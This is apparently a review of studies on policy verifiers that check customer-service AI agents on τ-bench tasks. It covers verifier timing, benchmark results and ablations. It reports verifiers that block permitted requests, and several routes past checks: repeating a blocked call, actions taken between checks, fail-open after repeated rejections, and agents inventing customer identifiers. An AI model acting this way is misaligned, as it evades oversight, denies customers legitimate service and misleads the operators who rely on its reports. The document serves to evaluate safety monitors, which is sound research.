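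### When the check must run

Even a verifier with every relevant fact can prevent a breach only if the program calls it in time. A theorem in *PolicyGuide* about this timing treats a conversation as a sequence of events, including the agent's messages and tool calls. The policy determines which complete sequences comply. A partial sequence is valid if it could still continue into a compliant one. A first deviation is an agent action that makes a valid sequence invalid.

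The theorem assumes an ideal verifier, which permits an action exactly when the sequence stays valid. The verifier must also be binding, meaning that a blocked action can't take place. Customers' replies and tool results never count as breaches by the agent. Under these assumptions, a schedule S for calling the verifier keeps every conversation valid if and only if

C(S) = D

where D is the set of first deviations that could occur and C(S) is the set for which the schedule calls the verifier beforehand.

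If the schedule covers all of D, the verifier stops every invalid action, so the sequence stays valid at each step. If the schedule misses one possible deviation, the agent can reach that point and take the invalid action unchecked. A later check can't make the sequence valid again, because an invalid sequence by definition has no compliant continuation.

It follows that, for systems like PolicyGuard, checking only write calls is enough if and only if every possible first deviation is a write call. The telecom domain doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a customer can't send picture messages. The support manual requires the agent to make sure that the phone has a signal, then that mobile data works, and only then to look for faults specific to picture messages. An agent might skip the first two steps and tell the customer to reset the phone's network settings. The customer makes the change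 on their own phone, so the agent may never make a write call, in which case a verifier that waits for one would never run.

The agent can also break policy after its last write call. When a customer pays an overdue bill, the telecom agent must take the payment and then check that the bill's status has changed to "paid" before telling the customer. A verifier that runs only on write calls can correctly approve the payment but can't stop the agent from telling the customer the bill is paid before checking.

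Order-bound rules are rare in the airline and retail policies, but those policies also restrict what agents say. For example, an airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer asks for it, and an unprompted offer breaks that rule as soon as the agent sends the message. A check on the later certificate call could block the compensation, but the customer would already have received the offer.

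*LEANGUARD* (2026) provides some evidence of such gaps. Its guard checks tool calls against rules written in the proof language Lean. In one τ²-bench experiment, a separate judge flagged 88 runs in which the guard had allowed every call that ran. Some involved requirements missing from the formal rules, such as not transferring a customer to human staff too early. But the 88 runs are not a count of real violations, because the judge was sometimes wrong and in many cases disputed a customer confirmation that the guard had on record.

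The timing theorem guarantees that the agent takes no invalid step, but not that it finishes the procedure. Ray illustrates the difference with the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm." After a payment, the sequence remains valid as long as a confirmation could still follow, even if the agent never sends one. A check before each action can't enforce such a rule without also blocking payments that would have been confirmed later.

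*PolicyGuide*'s system does not meet the theorem's assumptions. It calls its verifier after each customer message and after stopping an unauthorised write call, so the agent can deviate between these checks. According to a second corollary, this schedule is sufficient only if no first deviation can occur between checks. The verifier's guidance is also advisory, and an agent can get a stopped write call through by immediately repeating it.

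Both kinds of weakness appeared in the 18 failures among 160 telecom runs. In eight, the agent said the customer needed a transfer to human staff but did not make it before the next check. In the other ten, the verifier ordered a transfer although the policy still offered a repair, a mistake an ideal verifier would not have made.

### How much damage write calls do

The timing theorem treats all deviations alike, but a wrongly cancelled flight usually matters more than a question asked in the wrong order. The finding of Cuadron and colleagues that write-call errors cut the odds of success most comes from a logistic regression, which they fitted for three agents on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks:

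log(odds of success) = b₀ + b₁ × (write-call mismatch) + b₂ × (read-only mismatch)

Each mismatch is the absolute difference between the number of calls in a run and the number in a successful reference run, so one extra call and one missing call both give a mismatch of 1.

| Agent | Domain | Runs | Cut in odds per write-call mismatch | Cut in odds per read-only mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Airline | 297 | 87% | 4% |
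| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 297 | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 297 | 96% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 690 | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 345 | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 690 | 92% | 9% |

A cut in odds differs from a cut in the success rate. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. A 96% cut reduces the odds to 0.16 to 1, which lowers the success rate to about 14%, while a 19% cut lowers it to about 76%. All six write-call effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001). GPT-5's two read-only effects and Qwen's read-only effect on retail tasks were not distinguishable from zero.

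These numbers come from the paper's regression table. The abstract and introduction swap the airline and retail results, and a later passage gives a range for write calls (57 to 82%) that doesn't match the table. The direction of the result is the same throughout.

The regression measures "deviation" only by the number of write calls, so an agent that cancels the wrong reservation has a mismatch of zero because it made the expected number. The causal interpretation is also uncertain. Apart from the effect of grading by final records, an agent may make extra calls because it is already confused. The 297 airline runs for each model cover only 50 tasks, so they are not 297 independent observations.

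Cuadron and colleagues used the result to design SABER, which concentrates its checks on write calls. A second model restates each proposed write call in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. SABER also reminds the agent of the main rules before the call and removes less relevant parts of the conversation from its context. The researchers tested it on the original tasks and on their corrected version, with a simulated customer and three runs per setting:

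| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% → 63.3% | 58.5% → 78.2% | 64.3% → 71.6% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% → 62.6% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 81.4% → 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% → 56.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% | 73.3% → 78.3% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

On the corrected airline tasks with Qwen, the reminder alone raised success from 58.0% to 68.0%, confirmation alone raised it to 68.7%, and both together raised it to 78.7%. All three versions also trimmed the context. On retail tasks, each measure alone reached about 81%, but both together reached only 77.7%.

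These gains support checking write calls, although SABER's confirmation step differs from a policy verifier. A customer can catch a wrong date or payment card, but would still confirm a refund that the policy forbids. The regression also leaves out telecom, the domain where the timing theorem matters most.

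## Benchmark comparisons of agents with and without a verifier

Two studies in 2026 ran the same agents on the same tasks with and without a policy verifier, and their results seem contradictory. In one, PolicyGuard made three commercial models more reliable on airline tasks, almost entirely by improving how they handled forbidden requests. In the other, which used two small open models, a verifier barely changed success rates, and hardly any run both reached the goal and obeyed the rules.

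### PolicyGuard on the airline tasks

Kang and colleagues ran each of the 50 airline tasks four times for every combination of agent and check. The verifier was always the same model as the acting agent. For comparison they also tested ToolGuard, a code guard whose checks GPT 5.4 compiled from the policy and which never reads the dialogue. These are the pass^4 scores:

| Acting agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuard's gain over no check (95% interval) |
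|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.16) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.26) |

These gains amount to six, three and six tasks. Over the three agents there are 150 pairings of an agent with a task. The agents passed all four trials on 83 of them without a check and on 98 with PolicyGuard, a net gain of 15. Nearly all of it came from refusal tasks:

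| Acting agent | Refusal tasks passed, of 24 | Action tasks passed, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

With PolicyGuard, the agents passed all 288 refusal trials. On action tasks, the net gain was two out of 78. GPT 5.4 reliably completed only five of its 26 action tasks, with or without a verifier. When each attempt is counted separately, GPT 5.4's successes with the verifier rose from 83 of 96 refusal trials to all 96, but only from 45 to 46 of 104 action trials.

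A verifier can more easily correct an agent's mistake when the task calls for a refusal. If it blocks a forbidden cancellation, the agent only has to stop trying and explain why. When the task calls for an action such as a booking, the agent must also choose the right flight, payment card and number of bags, and a policy verifier has no grounds to block a permitted booking that gets these details wrong.

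Two of the three agents did worse with ToolGuard than with no check. In Kang and colleagues' paired counts, the three agents together passed five more refusal tasks and 11 fewer action tasks with ToolGuard, so their total fell from 83 to 77. The exception was GPT 5.4, which passed three more refusal tasks and lost no action tasks.

### Gemini's unchanged average

With PolicyGuard, Gemini's pass^4 rose by 12 points, while its pass^1 went from 0.700 to 0.695, or from 140 to 139 successes in 200 trials. Pass^4 rose because the successes were distributed differently across the tasks, with more tasks passed in all four trials.

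The published pass^k values contain enough information to recover that distribution. With PolicyGuard, Gemini's pass^4 is 0.600, so 30 tasks succeeded every time. Its pass^3 is 0.615, and the extra 0.015 can come only from tasks with three successes, each of which counts as a quarter of a task. That makes three such tasks. The same working with pass^2 and pass^1 gives the rest:

| Successes in four trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
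|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, no verifier | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 24 |
| Tasks, PolicyGuard | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 30 |

The number of tasks with mixed results fell from 22 to 10. Six more tasks succeeded every time, and six more failed every time.

Kang and colleagues' figures show that Gemini did better on refusals with the verifier but worse on permitted changes, which left its average almost flat. They instead interpret the result as the verifier making Gemini more consistent from trial to trial without changing how it performs in any one trial. Without the verifier, Gemini passed 18 refusal tasks in all four trials and failed at least once on each of the other six, so it succeeded in at most 90 of the 96 refusal trials. With the verifier, it succeeded in all 96. Since the overall total hardly changed, successful action trials must have dropped from at least 50 to 43 out of 104.

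All ten tasks that now failed every time were action tasks. False blocks are a likely cause, because Kang and colleagues report that Gemini applies the checklist more literally than the other two models do. An operator might still prefer ten predictable failures to 22 tasks with uncertain outcomes, but the customers in those ten tasks never get what they legitimately asked for.

GPT 5.4 did not show this trade-off. The number of tasks that failed every time was seven both with and without the verifier, so its six extra reliable tasks came from the mixed group. For Sonnet, the number that always failed fell from five to three with the verifier.

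By the same calculation, exactly 20 of the 50 tasks failed in all four trials with ToolGuard, for each of the three agents. These were probably much the same tasks each time, since the agents faced the same compiled checks. The results also show a weakness of pass^4 as a measure of a guard, which is that it can rise while pass^1 falls. ToolGuard raised GPT 5.4's pass^4 from 0.46 to 0.52 but lowered its pass^1 from 0.640 to 0.575, because it made outcomes more uniform across trials and many tasks failed every time. Sonnet's pass^1 fell the most, from 0.815 to 0.585.

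### How much the statistics support

The intervals in the first table come from a bootstrap. The researchers drew 50 tasks at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gain. They repeated this 10,000 times. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the recalculated gains. Only GPT 5.4's interval is entirely above zero. Gemini's touches zero and Sonnet's crosses it, so the gain for either model alone could be due to chance.

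Kang and colleagues therefore pooled the three agents in a McNemar test. This test ignores every task on which the two systems had the same outcome and looks only at those where they differed. If the verifier made no difference, such tasks should fall on either side about equally often. In 20 cases only the agent with PolicyGuard passed all four trials, and in five cases only the agent without it did. The test statistic is

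Z = (20 − 5) / √(20 + 5) = 3.00

which corresponds to p = 0.003. Taken separately, refusal tasks split 13 to 0 and action tasks 7 to 5. The action result (p = 0.564) is what chance would often produce.

The calculation treats the 25 cases as independent, but they aren't, because the three agents attempted the same 50 tasks and their verifiers used the same checklist. If a task contains a trap that the checklist mentions, all three agents may gain on it for the same reason. GPT 5.4 and Gemini each gained six refusal tasks, and Sonnet gained one. In the worst case, these 13 wins come from only six distinct tasks. Six wins out of six would still have a p-value of about 0.03, so there would still be evidence for better refusals, though it would be weaker. It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond these 24 requests, all made to one invented airline.

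The results also depend on how accurate the answer keys were. Kang and colleagues cite the 2025 release of τ²-bench without naming a task version, and their study appeared three months after Sierra published its corrections. Their tasks appear to have had fewer faults than the originals, because Sonnet scored 81.5% without a verifier, while Cuadron and colleagues put the ceiling on the original airline tasks at roughly 70%. With PolicyGuard, Sonnet succeeded at least once on 47 of the 50 tasks, so there were at most three keys it could not satisfy. This evidence is indirect, since an agent can also satisfy a wrong key by making the same mistake that is in the key. The comparison between guarded and unguarded agents is still fair in the sense that both were scored against the same keys.

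### Retail and telecom

PolicyGuard provided almost no benefit in the other two domains. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the number of tasks passed in all four trials rose from 68 to 69 of 114 in retail and from 22 to 23 of 114 in telecom.

The retail figure comes from a second run. In the first, the verifier cut the number of reliable tasks from 68 to 41, and all 27 lost tasks were action tasks. Kang and colleagues explained that the verifier was still using the airline prompt and blocked legitimate retail procedures because it took the retail checklist too literally. In the second run, the verifier ignored earlier breaches of the one-call-at-a-time rule. *PolicyGuide*, the follow-up paper, reports both results, with 0.360 in its main table and 0.605 in the text and detailed breakdown.

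That correction recovered 28 tasks, far more than the verifier gained in any domain. But the researchers scored the corrected prompt on tasks where they had already seen the old one fail. A company applying a verifier to a new policy would start with an uncorrected prompt, as in the first run, so it would want to test the verifier on permitted requests before letting it block anything.

A verifier has little room to improve results in retail. Kang and colleagues count only seven refusal tasks there, and the agent already passed six of them without a verifier. On the other 107 tasks, a verifier can only do harm, through false blocks, unless it also catches real mistakes. The timing theorem predicts the limit in telecom, where the agent makes few write calls for the verifier to check.

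One task out of 114 is also well within the variation between runs. Both papers tested the unguarded GPT 5.4 on the benchmark's smaller test sets of 40 tasks each. It passed 20 retail tasks and 12 telecom tasks in all four trials in one paper, and 23 and 10 in the other. PolicyGuard passed 23 retail tasks in the first paper, three more than that paper's baseline but the same as the other's.

The two papers also disagree about what the 114 telecom tasks are. Kang and colleagues first labelled 88 as refusal tasks and 26 as action tasks. In *PolicyGuide* the split is 43 and 71. The runs are the same, but they tell different stories under the two sets of labels:

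| Labels | Refusal tasks passed, no verifier → PolicyGuard | Action tasks passed, no verifier → PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 88 refusal, 26 action | 8 → 9 | 14 → 14 |
| 43 refusal, 71 action | 19 → 21 | 3 → 2 |

Under the first labels, GPT 5.4 fails nine in ten refusal tasks and completes about half of the permitted changes. Under the second, it passes almost half of the refusal tasks and completes hardly any of the changes. The second set of labels fits the design of the domain better and is nearer to the balance in the smaller telecom test set, which both papers divide into 21 refusal and 19 action tasks. Until someone settles the labels, only the totals are safe to use for telecom. The airline labels are the same in both papers, and the retail labels differ by three tasks.

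### Weaker and stronger agents

If a verifier mainly compensates for an agent's carelessness, better agents should need it less. Kang and colleagues tested a weaker agent, GPT 5.4 mini, with a second copy of the model as its verifier. Its pass^4 on the airline tasks rose from 0.20 to 0.36, or from 10 tasks to 18. The number of refusal tasks it passed rose from 9 to 16, and the number of action tasks from 1 to 2. With ToolGuard, the same agent passed 16 tasks, all of them refusals.

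Counted in tasks, then, the gain was largest for the weakest agent and smallest for the strongest. Counted as a share of the tasks that the agent had been failing, it hardly varied:

| Acting agent | Tasks not passed reliably, no verifier | Net gain with PolicyGuard | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 | 6 | 23% |
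| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 3 | 21% |

Four agents on one set of tasks are too few to conclude that a verifier removes a fifth of any agent's failures, and the pattern seems accidental when the results are split by kind of task. PolicyGuard removed every refusal failure that GPT 5.4, Gemini and Sonnet had, but Sonnet had only one. An agent slightly better than Sonnet would have no refusal failures to remove, so any gain would have to come from action tasks, where the three main agents together gained two.

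The experiment also pairs the stronger agent with a stronger verifier, and one further test partly separates their effects. When GPT 5.4 mini checked the full-size GPT 5.4, the pair passed 22 of the 24 refusal tasks in all four trials, compared with 16 when it checked a mini agent. The small verifier removed four of the full-size agent's six refusal failures and seven of the mini agent's 15. A weaker agent probably makes more forbidden calls for the verifier to catch, and under pass^4 a single miss in four trials fails the task. On action tasks, the full-size agent did slightly worse with the small verifier, passing four instead of five.

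How much a verifier helps depends on what the agent still gets wrong. Gains on refusals shrink as agents improve because fewer errors remain to correct. The pooled result of 7 to 5 does not settle whether a verifier can help a strong agent complete permitted changes.

### The Verifier Tax study

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested much weaker agents in *The Verifier Tax* and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The title refers to the extra model calls and tokens that checking requires. The agents ran on two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with about 20 billion parameters, and GLM-4-9B, with about nine billion. A third small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played the customer. The researchers ran every task in the original τ-bench three times for each agent model and each of three designs, for a total of 2,970 runs.

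The simplest design, Tool-Calling, runs the model's actions immediately. In the second, Triad, the same model takes three roles in turn. A planner decides the next step, an actor turns it into a tool call or a message, and a verifier approves or rejects that call or message using general judgment, without the policy. The third design, Triad-Safety, adds explicit policy rules to the verifier's prompt. If the verifier rejects an action, the actor receives the reason and tries again.

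Sah and colleagues divided successful runs, meaning those that reach the correct final records, into two groups. A run is a safe success if an audit finds no violations and an unsafe success if it finds at least one. This distinction addresses the gap in τ-bench's grading that lets an agent skip the confirmation and still score 1.

| Model and domain | Success: Tool-Calling / Triad / Triad-Safety | Safe success: Tool-Calling / Triad / Triad-Safety |
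|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 25.3% / 23.3% | 0.0% / 0.7% / 0.0% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 26.0% / 25.3% | 0.7% / 5.3% / 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 20.0% / 21.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 5.5% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 4.4% / 2.9% |

Adding a verifier changed the success rate by less than four percentage points in either direction. The rate of safe success stayed between zero and 5.3% (eight of 150 runs). Including policy rules in the verifier's prompt didn't help. In three of the four rows, Triad-Safety had a lower rate of safe success than Triad, whose verifier had no policy.

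The most common violation was an invented identifier. In one retail run, the customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give personal details. The agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. Sah and colleagues report that the lookup gave the agent access to an account and that the run was scored as a success. They found this type of violation in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

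They also report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, a figure from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the audit. In Triad-Safety, the verifier for this model and domain intervened 157 times over 345 runs, so more than half of the runs had no intervention, yet the audit found violations in nearly every run. The 94% must be based on a narrower definition of non-compliance than the audit's, and it doesn't mean that only 6% of violations got through.

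### What recovery meant

Sah and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the actors, which in their view cannot find a compliant alternative after a block. They define the recovery rate as the share of runs with at least one intervention that end in success, and they report rates from almost zero to 21% in the abstract.

The near-zero end of the range of recovery rates is based on very little data. It refers to blocks on safety grounds, and GPT-OSS-20B had only three of these on retail tasks. The same model's recovery rate over all policy blocks on retail tasks was 17.4%.

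These low rates are close to the same agents' overall success rates. In Triad-Safety, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 20.9% of airline runs with a block and 23.3% of all airline runs. GLM-4-9B succeeded in 23.9% and 25.3%, and on retail tasks it did slightly better in blocked runs (6.1%) than overall (5.5%). Across both verified designs, runs with no errors or rejections succeeded 21.3% of the time, and runs with rejections but no errors succeeded 18.7% of the time. A block was associated with a small drop in success, and most of the failures would probably have happened anyway. Tool errors, such as badly formed arguments, were associated with a larger drop, to 13.1%, and runs with both errors and rejections succeeded only 7.7% of the time.

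The verifier may reject an actor's proposal three times in a turn, after which the system runs the last proposal regardless. The check therefore fails open after repeated rejections, which seems as if it could have spoiled the results. Sah and colleagues chose this rule to keep conversations moving, and they count any violation that results.

The handling of a third rejection made very little difference to the results. Only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier reached a third rejection, and one of those succeeded. When the researchers rescored all the runs as if a third rejection ended them in failure, only one success rate changed, by 0.3 points. More than 95% of the 2,414 sequences of rejections ended after one rejection. The actors usually produced something on the second try that the verifier accepted, and then failed the task for other reasons.

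### The strict audit

The audit has a much larger effect on the results. A script labelled the violations, and Sah and colleagues cross-checked its labels with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test. The script flags record changes made before an identity check, changes made without a summary and an explicit yes, and breaches of data integrity. The last category includes made-up arguments and any identifier "not grounded in retrieved environment state".

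Taken literally, that definition rules out normal customer service. Customers have to identify themselves to get help, and the agent has to look up the name, email address or booking number they give, which no tool has returned yet. A script that accepted only identifiers from earlier tool results would flag the first step of almost every conversation.

An example from the study suggests that something like this happened. Sah and colleagues present a run from the airline domain, with GPT-OSS-20B in the Triad-Safety design, as a case of successful recovery. The customer claims to have booked ten hours ago and demands a refund. The agent asks for a user ID, looks up the reservation and plans to grant the refund. The verifier rejects this because the record shows an older basic economy booking without insurance. The agent then explains the rule, refuses again when the customer insists, and transfers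 the customer to human staff. The run earned full marks. However, the rate of safe success for this combination of model, domain and design is 0.0%, so if the run belongs to the main set, the audit counted it as unsafe.

The verifier also could not have prevented the most common violation. Under its printed prompt, it must approve tools that search for data, including those that find a user's ID, because an agent can't verify an identity without searching first. Invented names enter through these lookups. The prompt template includes the plan and the proposed action but not the conversation, so the verifier would have had nothing to compare a name with. In the showcase run, however, it cited the booking date, so some of the record must have reached it, perhaps through the plan.

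Sah and colleagues limited conversations to 15 turns for GPT-OSS-20B and 30 for GLM-4-9B. To find out whether the shorter limit held GPT-OSS-20B back, they ran it on retail tasks with limits of up to 80 turns. Its success rate rose from 3.2% at 15 turns to 5.2% at 30 and then stopped rising. But in the main runs, the same model had reached about 21% on retail tasks with 15 turns. They attributed the gap to randomness in the simulated customer. That explanation seems too weak, since the standard error in the main runs was about two points, and some other difference between the two sets of runs is more likely.

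### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree less when compared on the same measure. On single attempts at airline tasks, graded by the final records, PolicyGuard changed the success rate by 7 points for GPT 5.4, 3 for Sonnet and −0.5 for Gemini. The verifiers in Sah and colleagues' study changed it by between −3.4 and 2.6 points, so the ranges overlap. The headline results differ so much because Kang and colleagues emphasise success in all four of four trials (pass^4), which depends on consistency, while Sah and colleagues emphasise runs with no violation at any step, which are rare under their audit. PolicyGuard's pass^4 does not detect skipped steps that leave the right final record, but Kang and colleagues measured those separately.

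The agents also differed widely in ability. Without a verifier, GPT 5.4 succeeded in 64% of airline trials and GPT-OSS-20B in 23%. A verifier can tell an agent to ask about insurance, but the agent will still fail if it then searches for the wrong flight or garbles its tool arguments. GPT 5.4 mini, a weak agent, did benefit from a verifier, though mostly on tasks where the right response to a blocked action is to stop.

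Finally, PolicyGuard's verifier judges only write calls and has access to the whole conversation, while Triad's judges every message and call using a prompt template that contains little more than a plan and a proposed action. Triad's verifier can interrupt a harmless greeting or a necessary question, and its prompt includes an instruction to allow greetings. Triad also adds a planner, so the comparison with Tool-Calling measures the whole system, not just the verifier.

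The results agree most closely on permitted changes, where neither verifier did much to improve its agents' ability to carry out a legitimate request correctly. With PolicyGuard, agents reliably completed a net two more of the 78 action tasks. In the other study, most runs failed whether or not the verifier had blocked anything.

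## Experiments that remove one part of the verifier at a time

With PolicyGuard, GPT 5.4 passed 29 of the 50 airline tasks in all four trials, up from 23 without it. PolicyGuard's verifier reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist, runs as a separate model call, and explains why it blocks an action. Kang and colleagues tested versions without one or more of these parts to find out which ones matter. The table gives their published rates for GPT 5.4 as counts. Its second column shows whether a single unmet requirement forces the verifier to block.

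| Version | Single unmet requirement forces a block | Refusal trials passed, of 96 | Action trials passed, of 104 | Tasks passed in all four trials, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | n/a | 83 | 45 | 23 |
| Raw policy without dialogue | Yes | 95 | 0 | 23 |
| Raw policy | Yes | 92 | 27 | 24 |
| Checklist only | Yes | 96 | 30 | 28 |
| Policy plus checklist | No | 96 | 46 | 29 |

All four verifiers improved refusals. They differed far more on permitted changes. Only the recommended version, which had both the policy and the checklist, did as well on those as having no verifier.

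### Dialogue

Hiding the conversation from the verifier had the largest effect. Kang and colleagues removed every message between the customer and the agent from the raw-policy verifier's input, leaving the tool calls and their results. The agent failed all 104 action trials in this setup, but passed 27 (a pass^1 of 0.26) when the verifier could see the messages. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001 over the 26 tasks).

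Kang and colleagues conclude that the dialogue is the input that PolicyGuard depends on. This is true in that the verifier can't approve anything without it, but dialogue alone doesn't produce the gain. GPT 5.4 with no verifier passed 45 action trials, a pass^1 of 0.433. With a raw-policy verifier that saw the full dialogue, it passed 18 fewer action trials and only nine more refusal trials, so its overall success rate on single attempts fell from 64% to 59.5%.

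Reading the dialogue didn't help with refusals either. The verifier that couldn't read it passed 95 refusal trials, against 92 for the verifier that could. The version that never let an action task succeed tied with the unguarded agent on pass^4. It reliably passed 23 refusal tasks and no action tasks, while the unguarded agent reliably passed 18 refusal tasks and five action tasks.

The prompt also contributed to the total collapse on action tasks. The airline's policy requires an explicit yes from the customer before every write call, and under the prompt, the verifier must treat a required step as unmet if it never took place. A verifier that follows both but sees no messages has to block every write call. The missing "yes" could therefore explain the whole result, so the experiment can't show whether the verifier also needs the rest of the conversation, such as the customer's reason for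 cancelling.

ToolGuard, the code guard, doesn't read the dialogue either, yet *PolicyGuide* reports a pass^1 of 0.212 (22 of 104 trials) for it on the same action tasks. Its compiled checks can't look for a confirmation, so they presumably let calls through without one. The theorem about call-only guards implies that hiding relevant history leads to errors, but the kind of error depends on what the guard does when evidence is missing. PolicyGuard blocks the call, so it stops changes that the policy permits.

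### Policy text and the verdict rule

The checklist-only version keeps the dialogue but removes the airline's policy document. Adding the document back raised the number of successful trials on action tasks from 30 to 46 (from 0.288 to 0.442 in pass^1). The verifier blocked 44.1% of write calls, down from 60.1%, and refusals stayed at their maximum. The number of action tasks that the agent passed in all four trials rose only from four to five.

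Kang and colleagues explain that a verifier with only a checklist can't tell when an item doesn't apply, as with the requirement that the customer supply the reservation number.

However, the checklist is strict in the checklist-only version and advisory in the recommended version, so the 16 extra successes are the combined effect of more information and a more lenient verdict rule.

The raw-policy version has the same problem because its prompt, as Kang and colleagues describe it, keeps the strict wording and tells the verifier to check all the policy's requirements. The two strict versions, one with only the policy and one with only the checklist, had nearly the same results on permitted changes. The agent passed 27 and 30 action trials, and the verifier blocked 59.0% and 60.1% of write calls. Success returned to the unguarded level only in the version with the lenient rule, so the rule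 may account for most of the improvement on action tasks.

A version with the policy, the checklist and the strict rule would settle the question, but Kang and colleagues don't report one. It would differ from the raw-policy version only in having the checklist, from the checklist-only version only in having the policy, and from the recommended version only in its verdict rule. In their retail results, correcting one instruction recovered 28 tasks, which shows how much a prompt's wording can matter.

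The results for the other two models complicate this explanation, because a strict rule evidently doesn't make every model block more. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the raw-policy verifier blocked 13.7% of write calls and the recommended one blocked 37.1%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they blocked 37.5% and 57.8%. The researchers ran the checklist-only version only on GPT 5.4, so the effect of removing the policy is unknown for the other two models.

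### The checklist

For the checklist, there are results from all three acting agents:

| Acting agent | Tasks passed in all four trials: no verifier | Raw policy | Policy plus checklist | Checklist version's lead over raw policy in pass^4 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 23 | 24 | 29 | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.20) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 37 | 39 | 0.04 (−0.04 to 0.12) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 25 | 30 | 0.10 (−0.02 to 0.22) |

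With a verifier that had the raw policy, each agent passed one more task, three in total. PolicyGuard's full gain was 15 tasks, and the other 12 came only when the researchers added the checklist and relaxed the verdict rule. Nine of those 12 were refusal tasks. The pattern was clearest for Gemini, which reliably passed 18 refusal tasks both with no verifier and with the raw-policy verifier, and all 24 with the checklist.

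The two comparisons suggest that the checklist improved refusals, while the lenient verdict rule, the policy text or both protected permitted changes. The lenient rule probably doesn't explain the better refusals, because it should let more forbidden calls through, yet the agents refused more reliably under it. GPT 5.4 also passed every refusal task with the checklist under the strict rule. A list of named requirements may help because the verifier looks for each condition separately and is less likely to overlook one in a long document.

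The statistical support is modest because only GPT 5.4's interval excludes zero and all three agents attempted the same 50 tasks. Results with smaller models are mixed. When GPT 5.4 mini served as both agent and verifier, it passed 18 tasks both with and without the checklist. When it checked the full-size GPT 5.4, the checklist raised the number of tasks passed from 22 to 26.

An independent test found almost no benefit from a checklist. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted PolicyGuard with Claude Opus 4.8 in a simulated shop, where some customers try to talk the agent into forbidden actions. They wrote a checklist by hand, then removed it without changing anything else. The agent failed a task if it took a forbidden action or didn't reach the permitted outcome. It failed 25.34% of the attack tasks with the checklist and 26.53% without it, a difference of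 about two tasks in 150.

The checklist slightly reduced the share of legitimate requests the agent completed. It completed 84.76% with the checklist, 86.90% with the verifier but no checklist, and 92.62% with no verifier. This experiment used a different domain from the airline one, a stronger agent and dishonest customers, and its attack tasks are variations on only 17 scenarios. The result suggests that the checklist's benefit depends on the policy, the model or the quality of the list, but it doesn't refute the airline result.

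Errors in a checklist can lead to lost sales. In one airline task, Gemini's verifier required the agent to formally offer insurance again, with its cost and benefits, after the customer had already declined it. The unguarded agent passed this task in all four trials, and the guarded agent passed it in two. The checklist had presented descriptive details about insurance as if they were a compulsory script.

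Kang and colleagues' small test of checklists written by different models adds little evidence here. It covered only action tasks, so it could not have detected the benefit a checklist seems to have on refusals.

### A separate judge

Kang and colleagues also tried the self-check with GPT 5.4, using the same policy and checklist. The agent's pass^4 rose by 4 points (two more tasks) with the self-check, compared with 12 points (six more tasks) with the separate verifier.

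The difference of four tasks is weak evidence by itself. Even in the case most favourable to the verifier, where its results differed from the self-check's on only those four tasks, an exact McNemar test would give p = 0.125. The researchers also ran the self-check on only one model, so they can't show whether a more careful agent would need a separate judge.

The comparison also changes three things at once. A separate verifier starts a fresh conversation, where the proposed call appears as material to judge rather than as the model's own last move. It has a different role, which is only to check the call. It can also block the call, whereas a self-checking agent makes the final decision about its own proposal. The fresh conversation can still include the shared context described earlier. PolicyGuard's verifier reads nearly everything the agent has read, but as text inside a new prompt.

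Research on how models judge their own work offers some evidence about the first of these. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on code and computer-use tasks. Models rated their own actions both in the conversation where they had produced them and in a new conversation, where the same actions appeared in the user's message. They tended to rate the actions as safer and more correct in the original conversation.

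Software tests showed which code patches worked, so the researchers could measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the request came one turn after the patch, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single turn. Most of the harm came from inflated ratings for broken patches, the ones a check has to catch. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

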